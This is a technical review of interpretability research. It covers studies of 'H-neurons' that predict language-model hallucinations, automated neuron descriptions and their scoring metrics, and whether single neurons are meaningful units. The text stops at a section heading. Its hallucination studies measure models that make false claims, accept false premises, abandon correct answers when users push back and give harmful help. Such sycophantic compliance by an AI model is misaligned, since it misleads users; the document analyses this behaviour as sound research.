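A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) claimed that fewer than 0.1% of a model's hidden units, which it called H-neurons, are enough to predict hallucinations. It also claimed that H-neurons make models too eager to comply with users, and that they are already present after pre-training, before developers teach a model to follow instructions. Five later studies have tested parts of these claims.

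### How the pipeline selects H-neurons

Gao and colleagues had each model answer general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times each with random sampling. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without refusing to answer. This selection leaves out lucky guesses and occasional slips. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that contained the actual answer, such as a name or a date.

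The score for each hidden unit is CETT, the length of the vector that the unit adds divided by the length of the feed-forward part's whole output:

CETT = ‖activation × output weights‖ / ‖feed-forward output‖

In the first section's example, a hidden unit with the value 2 added (0.2, 0.6, 0.0, −0.4) to the running total. That vector has a length of about 0.75, so if the whole feed-forward output had a length of 10, the unit's CETT would be 0.075.

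The formula comes from work on making models faster by skipping hidden units that contribute little. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) defined CETT ("cumulative errors of tail truncation") as the length of the skipped units' combined output divided by the length of the full output. In LLaMA-2 7B, skipping about 70% of the units gave a CETT of only 0.2 and lowered benchmark scores by about 1%. Gao and colleagues applied the same ratio to one unit at a time.

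CETT measures how much a unit adds, not whether the addition affects the answer, so the paper overstates the result by describing it as a measure of "causal efficacy". CETT also doesn't capture direction. A unit with the value 2 on true answers and −2 on false ones gets the same CETT for both, so a probe could not use the difference.

For each response, Gao and colleagues averaged every unit's CETT over the answer words and, separately, over the other words. The averages over false answers were the positive examples. Those over true answers and all other words were the negatives, which discourages the probe from selecting units involved in stating facts or in grammar. (The paper's formula for the labels swaps true and false answers, but the text makes the intended labels clear.) They then fitted the probe, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, and called the units with positive weights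 H-neurons.

The number of H-neurons depends on the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected units suppressed. This favours units whose suppression does little harm to TriviaQA accuracy, so finding that H-neurons have this property would not be independent evidence about them.

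### The original evidence

Gao and colleagues tested six models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. On new TriviaQA responses, half of them false, probes on the H-neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for probes on the same number of random neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the H-neurons were about 35 of the 348,160 hidden units.

Without retraining, the same probes scored 7 to 17 percentage points higher than probes on random neurons, both on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and on questions people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open). They also did better in five of the six models on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, the H-neuron probe scored 43% and the random-neuron probe 51%, although Gao and colleagues write that H-neurons did better across all models and settings.

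To test whether the H-neurons affect behaviour, they multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 and measured how often each model accepted a false premise, followed a misleading passage, abandoned a correct answer when the user expressed doubt, or gave harmful help. These forms of compliance generally became more frequent as α increased, by an average of about 3.0 points per unit of α in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady, and in Gemma 3 4B the rate of abandoning correct answers first rose and then fell.

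To test the claim about pre-training, the researchers applied the probes to the base models, the versions not yet trained to follow instructions. The probes still separated true from false answers much better than chance. Instruction training had also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. On a scale where 0.5 is average and 1 is the least changed, H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. These results are good evidence that the signal exists before instruction training, but they don't show that base models use these neurons to produce false answers.

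Gao and colleagues' best argument is the range of results they got from one small set of neurons. A probe trained only on trivia questions also worked on biomedical ones, and scaling the neurons it selected changed behaviour unrelated to trivia in the direction they had predicted. These results would be unlikely if the neurons only marked difficult trivia questions.

The argument has two gaps. Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons with random neurons for detection, but report no such comparison for scaling. They also give no figures on whether suppressing H-neurons makes answers to ordinary questions more accurate. They write that simple suppression or amplification is "insufficient for effective control".

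### A random control for compliance

Hugo Nguyen filled the first gap with a replication on Gemma 3 4B, published on a personal website. The pipeline selected 38 neurons, and the probe was right 76.5% of the time on separate data, almost the same as Gao and colleagues' 76.9% for this model.

Nguyen then scaled the neurons on FaithEval, the test with misleading passages. According to the project log *Progress*, compliance rose from 64.2% at α = 0 to 70.5% at α = 3, a slope of 2.09 points per unit of α. For eight random sets of 38 neurons, the slope was 0.02. This difference is the clearest evidence that H-neurons affect compliance more than arbitrary neurons do.

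The random sets may still be too weak a control. Zhang and colleagues found that most hidden units add very little to a layer's output while a few add a lot, so tripling a typical random unit changes the output very little. H-neurons probably add more, because L1 probes tend to favour inputs with large values. A stricter control would scale random units whose CETT is as high as the H-neurons'.

FaithEval is also an odd measure of over-compliance. Its prompts contain a false passage and an instruction to answer from it, so a model that goes along with the passage is following instructions.

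Nguyen's summary, *Core story*, gives two reasons to doubt that the 38 neurons are individually special. The top-ranked neuron passed none of six checks of its importance. With a weaker penalty, the probe gave positive weights to 219 neurons. Nguyen concludes that the pipeline finds a distributed detector, not a single point of control.

### Five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues tested whether the signal is found only in the selected neurons. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and searched for H-neurons separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. They kept the rule of ten right or ten wrong answers, but labelled whole responses and judged them by matching text.

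They also counted refusals as incorrect, whereas Gao and colleagues had excluded them from the false answers. A question therefore counted as a hallucination if the model refused to answer it all ten times. Their probe could score well partly by detecting refusals, which are the opposite of over-compliance.

Detection held up, with AUROCs for Gemma 3 4B of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma 4B scored slightly lower on all three. The NQ-Open result was not very stable, since another run gave 0.702.

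Cavus and colleagues write that their results on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original gaps, but the two studies define the gap differently. Gao and colleagues subtracted the accuracy of random neurons from the accuracy of H-neurons, which gave 14.9 points for Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA. Cavus and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the AUROC, which gave 0.311.

A fairer comparison uses accuracy and probes trained only on TriviaQA, as in the original study. Cavus and colleagues' probe had an accuracy, averaged over the two classes, of 71.2% on TriviaQA, 78.1% on BioASQ and 65.3% on NQ-Open. The original study's figures were 76.9%, 71.0% and 70.7%, respectively. Overall, the replication performed about as well as the original.

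The first three diagnostics look for signs that many other neurons carry the same signal:

- **Correlation:** the share of selected neurons whose activity has a correlation above 0.7, in either direction, with that of an unselected neuron.
- **Stability:** the average Jaccard overlap between the neurons selected from five bootstrap samples, which are random draws with replacement from the training data.
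- **Choice of penalty:** the share of selected neurons that also rank at the top when the probe uses an L2 penalty.

The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B.

| Diagnostic | Cause for concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Above about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Stability | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Choice of penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

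All nine results fail the thresholds, though Cavus and colleagues chose those thresholds and call them empirical guidelines. The correlation threshold is the hardest to interpret because each selected neuron's score is its highest correlation with any of about 348,000 possible partners. Cavus and colleagues don't report how often randomly chosen neurons have a partner above 0.7. If 80% of them did, the finding that 19 of 22 H-neurons do would be little evidence that H-neurons are unusual.

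In the stability result, a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 between two lists of ten means that they share about six neurons. The overlap would probably be lower with new questions, because bootstrap samples of the same data have many examples in common. The disagreement between penalties is expected if many neurons are correlated, so it adds little to the other two results.

The fourth diagnostic compares suppressing the H-neurons with suppressing random neurons from the same layers. On TriviaQA, suppressing nine H-neurons lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, or about 12 fewer correct answers on 500 questions. Suppressing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%, or about 7 fewer. Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that H-neurons have a causal effect, because the drop from suppressing them is statistically significant and random neurons did not reproduce it. But their significance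 test compares suppression with no intervention, and suppressing random neurons produced more than half of the same drop.

The drop is also the opposite of what anyone hoping to reduce hallucinations would want, since the model became less accurate without its H-neurons. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues. A less compliant model might refuse more often, and if the judge counted those refusals as errors, accuracy would fall even if the model gave fewer false answers. Counting refusals and false answers separately would test this explanation.

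The last diagnostic measures how many of the same neurons the search selects when it uses different data. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Four shared neurons is far more than chance would produce among 348,160, so the selection isn't purely arbitrary. The search selected neuron 4,146 in layer 16 for Gemma 3 4B on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and again for MedGemma 4B on BioASQ.

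Probes sometimes worked on new data even when the neurons did not recur. The NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the searches on the two datasets found no neurons in common. Different neurons must therefore carry some of the same signal. But the probe's accuracy on BioASQ was only 54%, because a threshold that suits one dataset can be wrong for another. Anyone using this detector on new questions would have to recalibrate it.

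### Medical questions and random neurons

*Readable but Not Controllable* examines four models, three of them medical, on four sets of medical questions. Each probe uses the hidden units of one layer at the first generated token. AUROC at each model's best layer ranged from 0.77 to 0.86.

The researchers ranked the neurons in each layer by their individual AUROC and compared probes on the top k with probes on random sets of the same size. The top-ranked neurons did better mainly when k was below about 50, and random sets matched them at about 300. Probes on 500 random neurons came within 0.007 of the best score in every model and beat probes on the whole layer, which had 11,008 or 14,336 neurons. A random set of 500 would contain about two of the top 50, so a probe can score well without nearly all of them.

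These results are consistent with the original comparison, because Gao and colleagues' set of about 35 neurons for Gemma 3 4B is in the range where selection helps. The random sets may have caught up partly because ranking neurons individually tends to select many that carry the same information, while a random set is more varied.

There is a more serious problem with the medical results. The researchers pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B, for example, got 74% of one set of exam questions wrong, but only 5% of one set of questions about research abstracts. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing the type of question. From the published counts, one can calculate the AUROC of a classifier that knows only which dataset each question came from:

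| Model | Knowing only the dataset | Best probe | 500 random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

For Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B, the probes predict hallucination hardly better than knowing which dataset a question came from. Within the two sets of exam questions, which make up almost three quarters of the data, their AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.58. Almost any set of a few hundred neurons can probably distinguish an exam question from a question about an abstract, so the success of random sets in these models is weak evidence about hallucination. Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence, because its probes also scored between 0.77 and 0.95 within each dataset.

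Which neurons rank highest also depends on how the researcher measures activity. Ranking by CETT and ranking by the unit's value before the model scales it gave almost the same AUROC, but the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons. An L1 probe kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons from a single layer, many more than Gao and colleagues found in an entire model, but these counts are not directly comparable because they depend on the penalty and the amount of data.

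The researchers then tried to reduce errors by changing the neurons with the highest CETT, or by shifting the whole layer's activations along directions associated with hallucination. None of these interventions did significantly better than the controls in 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to detect any but a large effect. Overall, changing selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012, and changing random ones shifted it by 0.008.

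Increasing the strength of the intervention made no clear difference either. The researchers take this as evidence that the interventions were not too weak. But if even the strongest version barely changed the output, it may still have been too weak. Intervening on a single layer may also have been too little, whereas Gao and colleagues scaled neurons throughout the model.

### Other domains and fake citations

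Gao and colleagues' test questions all asked for short factual answers. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, searched for H-neurons in five models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, across six domains: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgment and finding security flaws in code. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on, but 0.563 in other domains. Vaddi and Vaddi concluded that hallucination has no universal signature and that each domain involves different neurons.

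The domains also differ in format, which could explain much of the result. The finance questions ask for the sentiment of a sentence, and the moral and code questions have two possible answers, so a "hallucination" in these tasks is just a wrong classification. The best transfer was between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both require structured reasoning, but these are also the only two domains in which the model chooses among four or five written options.

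Some probes did much worse than chance in a new domain. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgment. Vaddi and Vaddi see this as evidence that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned which option the model chose. If most errors in code were wrong "yes" answers and most errors in moral judgment were wrong "no" answers, a probe that detected "yes" would tend to flag errors in code but correct answers in moral judgment. The test had only 66 examples, so part of the effect may be chance.

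The medical results are similar. In three of the four models, probes trained on one of the two sets of questions about research abstracts had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.90 on the other set, but only 0.47 to 0.59 on exam questions.

Vaddi and Vaddi's version of CETT leaves out the division by the layer's output and keeps the sign of the activation, so it isn't the same score as in the original study. Retraining with a different random seed changed about a third of the selected neurons (average Jaccard overlap 0.467). When they suppressed the selected neurons in three models, the error rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the neurons' activations had no clear effect either.

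Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, report more success. They asked Qwen2.5-32B to write academic references from memory and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a document's permanent identifier) separately. To reduce the instability of L1, they used an elastic-net probe on CETT scores and kept only neurons it selected in more than 12 of 20 random subsamples. This left 30 to 224 of the model's 1.77 million neurons for each of the five reference fields.

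Suppressing the neurons for titles raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing those for authors raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. DOI accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy for years and venues fell. Each condition had about 100 references, so each gain amounts to six or seven references.

Suppressing random neurons instead lowered title accuracy to 59.9%. Such a large drop is surprising when at most 224 of 1.77 million neurons were suppressed, and it makes the selected neurons look better by comparison. Even so, the overall difference between selected and random neurons was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

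Chen and colleagues consider amplification their clearest evidence. Multiplying the activations of the title neurons by 4 reduced title accuracy to 4.7%. But accuracy also fell to 0% for authors and 2.4% for DOIs, which looks more like general damage than an increase in one kind of hallucination. Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

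| Study | Models | What counts as a hallucination | Detection | Effect of changing neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Six, 4B to 70B | False answer in ten out of ten attempts | 70–84% accuracy on TriviaQA | More compliance with amplification; no random control |
| Nguyen | Gemma 3 4B | Follows the original pipeline | 76.5% accuracy | More compliance with amplification; none with random neurons |
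| Cavus and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, MedGemma 4B | No correct answer in ten attempts, refusals included | AUROC 0.61–0.97 | Accuracy 0.9 and 2.4 points lower with suppression |
| *Readable but Not Controllable* | Four, 7B to 8B | Wrong answer to a medical question | AUROC 0.77–0.86 on pooled data | No reliable effect on accuracy |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Five, 3B to 8B | Wrong answer or classification in six domains | AUROC 0.78 within a domain, 0.56 across | No significant effect on accuracy |
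| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Wrong detail in a citation | AUROC 0.81–0.92, from whole vectors | Better titles and authors with suppression, mixed results for other fields |

All six studies found that activations predict errors better than chance, at least on questions similar to those in the training data. But there is little evidence that only the particular neurons identified carry this signal, because different samples, penalties and scoring formulas select different neurons that predict errors about equally well. Gao and colleagues' weaker finding, that a small set of neurons is enough for a fairly good detector, still holds.

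The main dispute is about control. Differences between models can't fully explain it, because both Gao and colleagues and Vaddi and Vaddi scaled neurons in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But Gao and colleagues measured whether a model goes along with a user, while Vaddi and Vaddi measured whether it answers correctly. Neurons could make a model more likely to answer without affecting its factual knowledge. Such neurons might have no visible effect on a multiple-choice question, where the model has to choose an option.

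Differences in labeling could also lead researchers to different neurons. Gao and colleagues searched for neurons that are active while a model confidently repeats a false answer. The medical study read the signal at the start of the answer and counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so its probes may have found signs of a difficult question. Neither set of neurons necessarily causes errors, but the set Gao and colleagues looked for seems more likely to be related to the model's willingness to answer.

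Researchers could test this explanation on one model by scaling the original H-neurons on open-ended questions and counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately. If the neurons control compliance, suppressing them should turn false answers, and probably some correct ones, into refusals. If they control factual errors, suppressing them should turn false answers into correct ones.

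## Pipelines that describe a neuron in words

Some pipelines start with one neuron and return a short description of the text that activates it, such as "days of the week". Unlike the search for hallucination neurons, which started with a label and returned a list of neurons, they don't require the researcher to choose a concept beforehand, so the description may be of something nobody thought to look for. But without labels, the researcher needs another way to check whether the description is right.

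### Using GPT-4 to explain GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 hidden units in the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. They ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL to find the ones that activated each unit most (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*, course notes). For each unit, they then gave GPT-4 five excerpts of 64 tokens each (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026), with the unit's activation listed beside each token, and asked for a short description.

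Next, GPT-4 received only the description and some text, and predicted the unit's activation on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the prediction misses the weaker activation.

Bills and colleagues also defined a score based on intervention:

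ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the average activation)

The score is 1 if GPT-2 XL's output stays the same when the predicted activations replace the real ones, and 0 if the predictions do no better than the unit's average. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation between predicted and real activations, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

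Most of the descriptions scored poorly. In its announcement of the same name, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to describe. These averaged 0.718, though the search optimized for the score. Scores fell in deeper layers and in larger models.

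### Newer description systems

Describing neurons now costs much less. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write descriptions and published them for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that the descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 would cost $1,300 to $8,500, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

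Some systems from 2026 try to describe more of what neurons do. *NeuronScope* uses several language-model agents to explain neurons that respond to unrelated concepts. A single description of such a neuron tends to be vague. *ADAG* gives each cluster of neurons two descriptions, one of the input tokens that activate it and one of the output tokens that it makes more or less likely. It checks the output descriptions by having a language model predict, on a scale from −10 to 10, how strongly a neuron promotes or suppresses each possible continuation of a prompt.

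It is hard to say how much more accurate the newer descriptions are, because their scores aren't directly comparable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in description scores to choices in the pipeline.

The model that makes the predictions may also do well without using the description. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports this problem in a related task, where language models use explanations to predict another model's outputs. Concept-based explanations generally improved the scores by only one to three points over matched baselines. For neurons, repeating the scoring with descriptions of other neurons would be a useful control.

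### Strong activations and narrow corpora

A description based on the strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones, which are usually far more numerous. Human ratings often miss this, because raters typically see only the texts that activate the neuron most. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that such ratings measure only recall, the share of the neuron's high activations that fit the description. For example, the description "English text" would get a perfect score for almost any neuron in an English corpus. To address this, the paper uses a model to choose a wider selection of informative inputs to show raters.

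Even a neuron's strongest activations depend on the corpus. For example, a neuron might take the value 6 on song titles, 5 on dates and 4 on legal phrases. A researcher using music reviews would describe it as a song-title neuron, one using history articles without song titles would call it a date neuron, and one using contracts without song titles or dates would call it a legal neuron.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed that real neurons can mislead researchers in this way. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one corpus seemed to share one simple concept, but in another corpus the same neuron seemed to respond to something else. The paper traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the narrow range of sentences in common corpora. Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion, so a clear pattern among the top sentences is weak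 evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

A corpus can also omit a concept altogether. *FADE* (2025), a study of description quality, found that the descriptions of some sparse autoencoder features had gaps because the text used to write them lacked concepts such as "new line".

Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, which tests a description by having a language model write new text to fit it. The score is how much more the neuron activates on this text than on unrelated text. On artificial modules with known descriptions, SASC found the right description 88% of the time, but only about 67% with a restricted corpus or a lot of added noise.

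### Testing OpenAI's best descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description.

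On average, the units activated on 64% of the examples that fit their descriptions (precision), and 50% of the examples that activated the units fit the descriptions (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random units. One unit described as "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday, but not in one about Thursday. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day.

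This standard is strict because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from the strongest activations. A higher threshold might have improved recall, but it could only have lowered precision, since even fewer of the matching examples would have counted as activating the unit.

The original scores missed these errors because they were based on only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a unit that activates only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but this can affect the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If 0.1% of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%. Among the 300 descriptions, the correlation between GPT-4's score and F1 was −0.1, so above 0.8, a higher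 score did not indicate greater accuracy.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used the units for the concepts in their descriptions. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a set of units represents the year, replacing their activations with those from the same prompt about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They designed such tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and ranked the units in each layer by how confidently GPT-4 linked them to the concept.

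On most tasks, changing the top units in this ranking had about as much effect as changing random ones, though the effect was somewhat larger for numbers. Changing units whose activations correlated with the concept in the test inputs had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of these units accounted for 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. This comparison favours the correlation method, which chose units using the test inputs themselves, but it shows that the layers did contain units that affected the answers and that GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to finding them.

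The researchers found no task in which changing a single unit changed the answer as predicted. Other units may carry the same information, so the descriptions could still be right about what activates each unit.

Some descriptions are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". A description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether pasta or cheese counts.

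### Two tests for the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts the evaluation methods of 19 studies into one framework. In this framework, every method compares two lists of numbers, the neuron's activation on each input and the presence of the concept in the same inputs. The methods differ in the scoring formula, the source of the concept labels, the dataset, and whether each input is a whole text or a single token.

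A good formula should score the correct description higher than one that is too narrow or too broad. If a neuron activates on pictures of dogs and cats but not on other animals, "pet" is the right description, "dog" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad. "Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, while "pet" and "dog" both have perfect precision.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. The missing-labels test removes about half of the concept's labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test about doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A formula passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in each test.

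For example, take 100,000 words, of which 100 are past-tense verbs, and a neuron that takes the value 1 on exactly those verbs and 0 on all other words. In the missing-labels test, only 50 of the verbs keep their labels. In the extra-labels test, 100 other words also receive the label. The scores are:

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
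| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUROC, with the activation as the score | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.75 |
| Difference in average activation | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

AUROC and the difference in averages hardly change when half the labels are missing. The 50 unlabeled verbs count as negatives along with 99,900 other words, so they barely affect either score. If half of all words were past-tense verbs, the missing labels would lower both scores considerably. Oikarinen and colleagues found that most failures came from rare concepts like this one.

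Of the 18 formulas they tested, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds. On real neurons, removing labels noticeably lowered AUROC for only 53% of neurons and the difference in averages for 60%. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this version of AUROC "inverse AUC". The version they call AUC, which swaps the roles of neuron and concept, failed the extra-labels test instead.)

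Correlation also failed the extra-labels test when it was computed on a mixture of top and random inputs, as Bills and colleagues had done. The mixture included 25 random inputs, and in the past-tense example there is only about a 2.5% chance that any of them would be among the 100 extra labels. Huang and colleagues showed the same weakness with "2001".

Passing both tests doesn't prove that a formula is good, so Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons with known functions, such as the output units of image classifiers. They measured how well each formula separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, followed by AUROC at 0.76, the difference in averages at 0.70, and correlation on top and random inputs at 0.66. Output units may differ from hidden ones, so this ranking is less certain than the results of the two tests.

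### What the failures mean for neuron rankings

Researchers also use AUROC and the difference in averages, which is the basis of Probeless, to rank neurons for a chosen concept. The failures don't show that these rankings are wrong, because the tests change the labels for a single neuron, while a ranking compares different neurons using the same labels. If some past-tense verbs lack labels, it may even help to use a formula that missing labels hardly affect.

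However, both formulas can favour neurons that respond to too much. Suppose one neuron is active on 99 of the 100 past-tense verbs and nothing else, while another is active on all 100 and also on 100 present-tense verbs. The second neuron ranks higher by AUROC (0.9995 against 0.995) and by the difference in averages, even though it is less specific to the past tense. Intersection over union ranks the first neuron higher (0.99 against 0.5).

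If the 100 present-tense verbs are the only negatives, the broader neuron's AUROC falls to 0.5. Randomly discarding negatives to balance the classes doesn't have this effect, because the broader neuron is still active on only about 0.1% of those that remain. AUROC and Probeless can therefore be useful for making a shortlist, but calling a neuron on it a past-tense neuron requires a further test on ordinary text, with a score such as F1 or intersection over union.

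### Whether a neuron gets the same label again

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, December 2025) studies how much labels depend on the sample of inputs. It covers only image models and methods that choose a label from a fixed list.

They first proved limits on how far measured scores can be from their true values for all the labels on the list at once. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 possible labels, every measured accuracy is within about 0.023 of its true value with 95% probability. For AUROC, when the concept is present in 0.1% of inputs, the margin is about 0.73, which is too wide to be useful. Accuracy can be estimated more precisely, but it failed both of the earlier tests.

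To measure stability, Yan and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples from the inputs and ran two labelling methods, NetDissect and CLIP-Dissect, on each sample for three image models. The table shows how often the most common label appeared, on average, and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs.

| Model | NetDissect: most common label | NetDissect: labels for 90% of runs | CLIP-Dissect: most common label | CLIP-Dissect: labels for 90% of runs |
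|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

A single run of NetDissect on ConvNeXt-Base would often produce a label that most other samples would not. Yan and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a set of labels, starting with the most common and adding more until the set covers, for example, 95 of the 100 runs. The extra runs can take little computing time because the software computes the activations only once. In one test of CLIP-Dissect, 100 bootstrap samples added about 30% to the running time.

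They also guarantee a minimum probability that the set contains the correct label. This minimum depends on the number of runs, how many of them gave a label in the set, and the chance of error in a single run. The guarantee holds only if the correct label is on the list and its true score exceeds every other label's by a fixed margin. The second condition fails if a neuron responds equally to two concepts, and it may fail if the list contains near-synonyms. In practice, researchers don't know the true scores, so they can't check the margin.

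The proof also treats the runs as independent, although all the bootstrap samples come from the same inputs. If those inputs favour the wrong label, most of the runs may produce it. The guarantee is therefore weaker than it looks, though the frequencies are still useful for spotting unstable labels.

To apply this method to descriptions written by a language model, someone would also have to decide whether "dates" and "months and years" count as the same label. Bootstrap samples can't reveal the illusion found in BERT, because they all come from one corpus. To detect it, a researcher would have to describe the neuron again using a different kind of text.

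## Whether single neurons are the right unit

Ranking neurons or writing descriptions of them means treating each neuron as a meaningful part of the model. A neuron may not be one, because it is one coordinate of a vector, and the same vector can be written in many coordinate systems. Whether a concept appears in one neuron or in many can depend on which system the model uses.

### Rotating the coordinates

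Suppose someone replaces every activation vector h with Mh, where M is an invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix can undo its effect. A linear probe with weights w makes the same predictions on the new vectors if its weights become M⁻ᵀw, because

(M⁻ᵀw) · (Mh) = w · h

An unregularized probe can therefore predict the concept equally well from either version of the layer, but its individual weights change, and so does the ranking of the neurons.

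For example, suppose neuron 1 is 1 on past-tense verbs and −1 on other verbs, while neuron 2 is 1 in questions and −1 in statements. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2):

| Verb | Original neurons | Rotated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense, in a question | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Past tense, in a statement | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Not past, in a question | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
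| Not past, in a statement | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Before the rotation, a past-tense probe can use the weights (1, 0), which rank neuron 1 above neuron 2. After the rotation, the weights are (0.71, 0.71) and the neurons tie. Each rotated neuron is 0 on half of the verbs and gives no information about their tense. If the four kinds of verb are equally common, the best accuracy from one neuron falls from 100% to 75%. A researcher would call past tense localized in the original layer and distributed in the rotated one, although both layers contain the same information.

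High accuracy from a whole layer therefore can't show that its neurons are meaningful units. Finding the same neurons in new samples doesn't show it either, because the ranking of a rotated layer would be just as repeatable. An L1 penalty does make the probe depend on the coordinates, since rotation raises the total absolute weight in the example from 1 to 1.41, but the probe returns a ranking whether or not the layer is rotated.

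A researcher could test whether the choice of coordinates matters by applying a random rotation to the layer's activations and repeating the analysis. If the top 30 real neurons predict past tense much better than the top 30 rotated coordinates, the model's own coordinates have some special relationship to tense.

### Why hidden units have a better claim

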